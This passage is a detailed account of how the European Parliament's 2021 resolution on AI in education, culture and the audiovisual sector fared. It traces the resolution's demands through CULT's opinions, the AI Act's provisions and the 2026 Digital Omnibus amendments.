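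Marcel Kolaja described a technology faculty that trains an admissions system on the profiles of its graduates. Since few of them are women, the system may learn to reject women. He said such systems must count as high-risk. Kim van Sparrentak recalled the British grading algorithm, which she said had marked pupils from expensive private schools up and pupils from state schools down. Both examples fell within the two uses that the Commission had put in Annex III four weeks earlier, but neither speaker mentioned this. Van Sparrentak also raised a concern outside the proposal. She said that 70 per cent of Dutch primary schools were now "Google schools", and she wanted public investment and clear procurement rules so that education would not depend on a few large companies.

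Only two speakers clearly referred to the Commission's proposal. Laurence Farreng of Renew Europe said that her group expected a lot from it on disinformation and on protecting high-risk fields such as education. Paul Tang of S&D, the only speaker to compare the proposal with the report, said that the report "adds what is missing to the Commission proposal". He named paragraph 18 on targeted advertising and paragraph 45 on biometric identification, both of which he had also tabled as amendments.

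He was right that the proposal lacked both, but he overstated paragraph 45 when he summarised it as "no more online proctoring, no more cameras on school premises". The paragraph concerns automated biometric identification, so it would not affect an ordinary camera or a person watching an exam by video, and it permits whatever the law allows.

A third speaker, Svenja Hahn of Renew Europe, referred more loosely to pioneering work on a legal framework for AI. She wanted that framework to prohibit upload filters and biometric surveillance in public places. Kolaja also called for a ban on facial recognition in public, because governments could use it to persecute investigative journalists.

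Gabriel spoke twice without mentioning the proposal, perhaps because other commissioners had presented it. She talked about programmes in her own portfolio. She said the Commission would draw up ethical guidelines on AI and data in teaching. It had opened a call for experts on 23 April, wanted them to start in June and expected a first report by the end of the year. It was also adding AI to its framework of digital skills for citizens, and had commissioned a study of AI in the creative sectors, with results due in December. She agreed with the report that music streaming could favour some artists, languages and genres over others, and called for more transparent algorithms and fair pay for creators. She did not promise any legislation on the subject or respond to the disagreement about high-risk status.

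The criticism came from the ECR group. Dzhambazki, speaking as JURI's rapporteur, praised the passages on disinformation but accused the report's supporters of smuggling in "gender propaganda" and said that even robots would now have to conform to it. Margarita de la Pisa Carrión, a Spanish ECR member, called the idea of genderless robots absurd in a written statement. Both were referring to FEMM's passage on genderless images in paragraph 10, which makes an exception where "gender is a key factor". Beata Mazurek, who spoke for the group, did not raise the issue and called for coordinated investment, AI teaching at every stage of education and cooperation with innovative European companies.

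EPP members were more positive about the technology than about regulating it. Eva Maydell wrote that AI could free teachers from routine work and give pupils with impaired sight or hearing better access to lessons. In the EPP Group's statement of the same day, Verheyen said AI could help identify the needs of children with learning difficulties, provided a qualified teacher always oversaw it. She also urged governments to spend EU and national money on equipment and training.

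### The vote on 19 May

The plenary adopted the report the next day by 623 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions. The total does not show how each group voted, but at least fifty members of the right-wing ECR and ID groups must have voted for the report. The two groups together had about 135 members, and only 82 of the Parliament's 705 members opposed the text, abstained or did not vote.

The plenary made no changes to the report. The contents list of the European Parliament's *Minutes of the sitting of 19 May 2021* (2022) records a single vote on it, with no amendments or separate votes on individual paragraphs. The same list has at least 18 roll-call votes, several of them on amendments, for the report about AI and consumers, to which Verheyen had contributed CULT's opinion, so the plenary did not lack time or interest in AI. Members who disliked the passage on genderless robots could have sought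 a similar vote on this report, as could Verheyen if she wanted recital R removed.

Verheyen could also have updated the text. The Parliament's rules allow the rapporteur of an own-initiative report to table plenary amendments that take account of new information, and a draft law on the report's subject would surely have qualified. She tabled no such amendments, so on 19 May the Parliament asked the Commission to address education in its "forthcoming AI legislative proposals", which had been public for four weeks. It called for a legal framework for AI without responding to the one the Commission had proposed, and regretted the absence of culture from a White Paper that the Commission had already followed with a draft law. It also noted in recital AN that there was no legal framework on deepfakes. That was still true of the law in force, but members did not mention the disclosure rule that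 the Commission had just proposed.

The resolution appeared as P9_TA(2021)0238, and in Spanish as *La inteligencia artificial en los sectores educativo, cultural y audiovisual* (European Parliament, 2021). Accounts of it resembled the March press release. Cabrera Blázquez's short notice for the European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Parliament* (2021), began with bias, diversity and teachers' power to correct AI decisions. The European Parliament's own summary does mention high-risk status, but reports only the demand in paragraph 12 and leaves out the more cautious paragraph 42.

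## What became of the demands (June 2021 to December 2026)

The Commission replied to the resolution in document SP(2021)507. Parltrack lists the reply without its text, and a search found no public copy, so it is unclear what the Commission formally accepted, deferred or declined.

In March 2022 the Commission published a new version of its digital skills framework for citizens, with examples about AI. In October it published the ethical guidelines for teaching that Mariya Gabriel had promised. These steps met some of the milder requests. The demands for binding rules depended on the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, negotiated until December 2023 and adopted in 2024.

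### CULT's opinion on the AI Act

CULT could press its demands again because it was an associated committee on the AI Act, the status LIBE had held on Verheyen's report. Marcel Kolaja, the Greens' shadow rapporteur in 2021, drafted the committee's text. He consulted Baptiste Caramiaux, among others, whose 2020 briefing had shaped Verheyen's draft. CULT adopted the result, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022), on 15 June 2022 by 24 votes to none. Verheyen voted for it, as did Andrey Slabakov, who had abstained on her report.

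The opinion contains 71 amendments to the Commission's proposal. On education, CULT dropped the broadest demand of 2021, that all AI in the sector should count as high-risk. Instead, it asked to add two uses to the Commission's list: choosing a student's programme or area of study, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. It also stated that software that checks exam papers for plagiarism should not be high-risk. Verheyen had defended this approach in the plenary. Kolaja had argued for including the whole sector in 2020, but he now concentrated on decisions with serious consequences. "It makes a huge difference whether you pass the exam or not," he said, according to Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence* (2022).

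CULT turned several other demands into legal text. It extended the deepfake disclosure rule to written text and scripts, and required services that recommend news or cultural works to disclose their main parameters. It also added an article on AI literacy, which it defined as skills, knowledge and understanding regarding AI systems.

The committee's 71 amendments did not include the ban on biometric identification in schools and museums. In his preface, Kolaja announced a ban on remote biometric identification in all publicly accessible places, and high-risk status for AI that writes news articles or ranks audiovisual works, but the amendments contain neither. He presumably wrote the preface for his draft and did not revise it when the committee settled on less. The only remaining provision on biometric identification in schools was a recital saying that its use at close range could be high-risk,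 to be judged case by case.

### Education as high-risk

The AI Act as adopted lists four uses under education in Annex III, point 3, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, reproduces. They are:

- deciding who gets into an institution or which one they are assigned to;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning;
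- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access;
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The first two come from the Commission's proposal, though the lawmakers widened the second. It now refers to steering a person's learning, which covers many tutoring programs; in 2021 it was unclear whether they were covered. The third resembles CULT's amendment on study programmes, and the fourth follows its amendment on tests almost word for word. CULT is therefore the likely source of the fourth, but members of the two lead committees could also have tabled the same wording there, as Paul Tang had done with his amendments in 2020.

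The law therefore goes well beyond the Commission's list but falls short of recital R, which would have classed all AI in education as high-risk. A timetabling program, for example, is still not high-risk. Some systems within the four uses are also exempt, because a supplier can declare that its product performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Suppliers cannot use this exemption for systems that profile people, such as software that builds a profile of each pupil.

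Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The school or university using the system must assign that oversight to competent staff. These duties cover much of paragraph 43 of the resolution, but members had wanted full human supervision of every final decision on a student's evaluation. The law requires that someone be able to step in, but does not require a teacher to decide each grade.

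The law also lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2021 proposal had no such provision. A rejected applicant could use the explanation to prepare an appeal, but this is not the right of appeal that members had requested in paragraph 17.

### Biometric identification and emotion recognition

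Paragraph 45 of the resolution called for a ban on automated biometric identification in educational and cultural premises. Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the banned uses of AI, does not include this ban. As in the proposal, the ban on live remote identification applies only to law enforcement.

Elsewhere the law treats remote biometric identification as high-risk, "in so far as" EU or national law permits it. That is close to the exception in paragraph 45, so the practical difference may be smaller than it looks. Data protection law is still the main obstacle for a school that wants facial recognition. A system that only confirms that a pupil is the person named on a pass does not count as remote identification, so it falls outside this high-risk category.

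The law is stricter on emotion recognition than either the resolution or CULT's later opinion. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A supplier can no longer sell a school a camera system that claims to detect boredom from pupils' faces, for example. Paragraph 45 of the resolution was about identifying people, not inferring their emotions. In 2022 CULT wanted systems that monitor students' emotions during tests to be classed as high-risk, which would have left them legal.

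Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers only systems that use biometric data such as faces, voices or keystrokes, so software that guesses a pupil's mood from the content of an essay is not banned. The ban protects students and employees but not museum visitors. A museum may measure how visitors react to a painting if it informs them and uses a system that meets the high-risk requirements once these apply.

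### Deepfakes

Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. This largely meets paragraph 92. The law also requires the companies behind generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The Commission had not proposed this requirement in 2021. Such marking could help when the person publishing a fake ignores the rules.

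In 2022 CULT wanted people to receive the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", and the final article uses the same phrase. CULT also proposed to exempt evidently artistic, creative or fictional works. The lawmakers adopted this category but reduced the duty instead of removing it, so a film-maker must disclose the use of deepfakes in a way that does not spoil the film.

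The law still does less than members had asked for in 2021. As in the Commission's proposal, private individuals do not have to label their deepfakes, and no special limits apply to deepfakes during elections. The law follows paragraph 94, on labelling texts written by AI, even less closely. Its labelling duty covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most newspapers could qualify for this exemption through their normal editing.

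### AI literacy

CULT probably influenced the law most through Article 4, which had no counterpart in the Commission's proposal. In 2022 CULT proposed that suppliers and users of AI take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating systems on their behalf. The measures would have to take into account these people's knowledge, experience and training, where the systems would be used and whom they would affect. The 2024 text repeats nearly all of this but requires organisations to act only "to their best extent". The duty took effect on 2 February 2025.

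Article 4 applies to schools, but it is not what members had mainly wanted in 2021. A school that uses AI must see to its teachers' AI literacy, which fits the resolution's concern with teacher training, but it does not have to teach pupils about AI. The resolution's paragraphs on curricula and digital skills concerned the whole population, and the EU treaties do not allow the Union to harmonise what member states teach. CULT had proposed that the Union and the member states promote AI literacy through education and training, but lawmakers left that paragraph out of the article.

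The AI Act does not include CULT's proposed disclosure rule for recommendation systems. The Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, met part of that demand for online platforms. It also banned advertising based on profiling minors, a much narrower restriction than the limits on targeted advertising in paragraph 18.

### The Digital Omnibus and the delay for education

The AI Act's high-risk duties for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to make the Act easier to apply. It argued that companies would face higher costs than expected because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place.

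CULT opposed much of this. The French social democrat Emma Rafowicz drafted its position, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2026). The committee adopted the opinion (dated 6 March) on 5 March 2026 by 18 votes to none, with three abstentions. It was an ordinary opinion, as CULT no longer had the associated status it had held in 2022.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | CULT's position | Law as adopted |
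|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for education | Begin six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Keep 2 August 2026 | Begin on 2 December 2027 |
| AI literacy | Replace the duty on organisations with encouragement from the Commission and governments | Keep the 2024 duty | Keep a weaker duty |
| Marking of AI content by systems already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | No extra time | By 2 December 2026 |
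| Public registration of systems that suppliers exempt from high-risk status | Abolish | Keep | Keep, with less information |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No change | Ban | Ban |

The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. That was six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

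As of December 2026, a university can therefore use AI to grade exams or select applicants without the AI Act's high-risk duties, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. The delay may be longer than sixteen months. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Under the AI Act, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That presumably includes systems for many state schools, but a private school could use an unchanged older system for longer. Software that needs regular updates may lose the exemption sooner.

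CULT had a good case against the postponement. The Parliament had been calling for strict rules on AI in education since 2021, and schools were adopting the technology before the rules applied. The Commission also had a reasonable argument, since suppliers would have struggled to prove compliance without finished standards. Keeping the original date, as CULT wanted, would not have solved that problem. The lawmakers did at least replace the Commission's flexible start with a fixed date, which schools and suppliers can plan for.

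The outcome on AI literacy was closer to CULT's position. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duty survives in revised form. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of" AI literacy, whereas under the 2024 text they had to ensure a sufficient level. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A school could probably comply by offering its teachers suitable training, even if some of them learned little from it.

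The new article also requires the Commission and the member states to support these efforts, and the recitals mention an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary education that they could draw on. This restores a little of the public role that CULT had proposed in 2022, though the support is for organisations that supply or use AI, not for pupils.

CULT also got the ban that it and many others wanted on "nudification" tools. The Council and the Parliament both included versions of it in their negotiating positions. The resolution had called for legal frameworks against the malicious creation of deepfakes, and this is the first outright EU ban on AI tools that make one kind of deepfake.

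Other amendments failed, including one that would have required safeguards against schools becoming dependent on a single company's products, a worry Kim van Sparrentak had raised in the 2021 debate. Under another, children's personal data would have been "explicitly prohibited from being collected, processed or used any other way". CULT wanted to insert this ban into an article on detecting bias, where it could have hindered efforts to find out whether a school's grading system discriminated against some pupils.

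Users have had to disclose deepfakes since 2 August 2026. Only suppliers had four more months, until 2 December, to meet their duty to mark content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) therefore advised companies to put transparency first and not let the later dates for high-risk systems slow their preparations.

### Copyright and AI-generated works

In paragraph 71 of the 2021 resolution, members suggested considering protection for works generated by AI. The European Parliament (2026) took nearly the opposite view in its resolution of 10 March 2026 on copyright and generative AI, holding that content generated entirely by AI should remain ineligible for copyright protection. JURI, the committee that had supplied paragraph 71, also prepared the 2026 text, under the German EPP member Axel Voss.

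Parliament probably changed its position because the problem had changed. In 2021 members were considering how to reward a new kind of creation. By 2026 generative AI was in wide use, and artists and publishers were complaining that companies had trained it on their work without permission or payment. Protecting AI output would have given it the same legal standing as the human works it competed with. The new position is also easier to reconcile with paragraph 70 of the old resolution, which tied originality to an author's personality.

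The 2021 resolution asked the Commission to clarify when developers may use protected works as input. The AI Act partly answers this. It requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but it does not settle whether the exception for text and data mining in the 2019 Copyright Directive was meant to cover training such models. *European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI*, published by NEMO, a network of museum organisations, reports that Voss's text criticises that exception as unclear when applied to generative AI. The European Commission welcomed Voss's resolution in its July 2026 reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). Like Verheyen's, the resolution is not binding.

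CULT meanwhile began another own-initiative report, on the cultural and creative sectors in the age of AI (2025/2180(INI)), with the Hungarian EPP member Zoltán Tarr as rapporteur. NEMO expected it by the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether the committee or the plenary has adopted it, or what its position on AI-generated works is, so the March resolution is the better guide to the Parliament's current view.

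The 2021 request for a coherent European vision of AI in culture has also not yet been met. The European Commission's *AI Strategy for the Cultural and Creative Sectors*, a notice of a planned policy paper, gives the first quarter of 2027 as an indicative date for the paper and warns that the timing and content may change.
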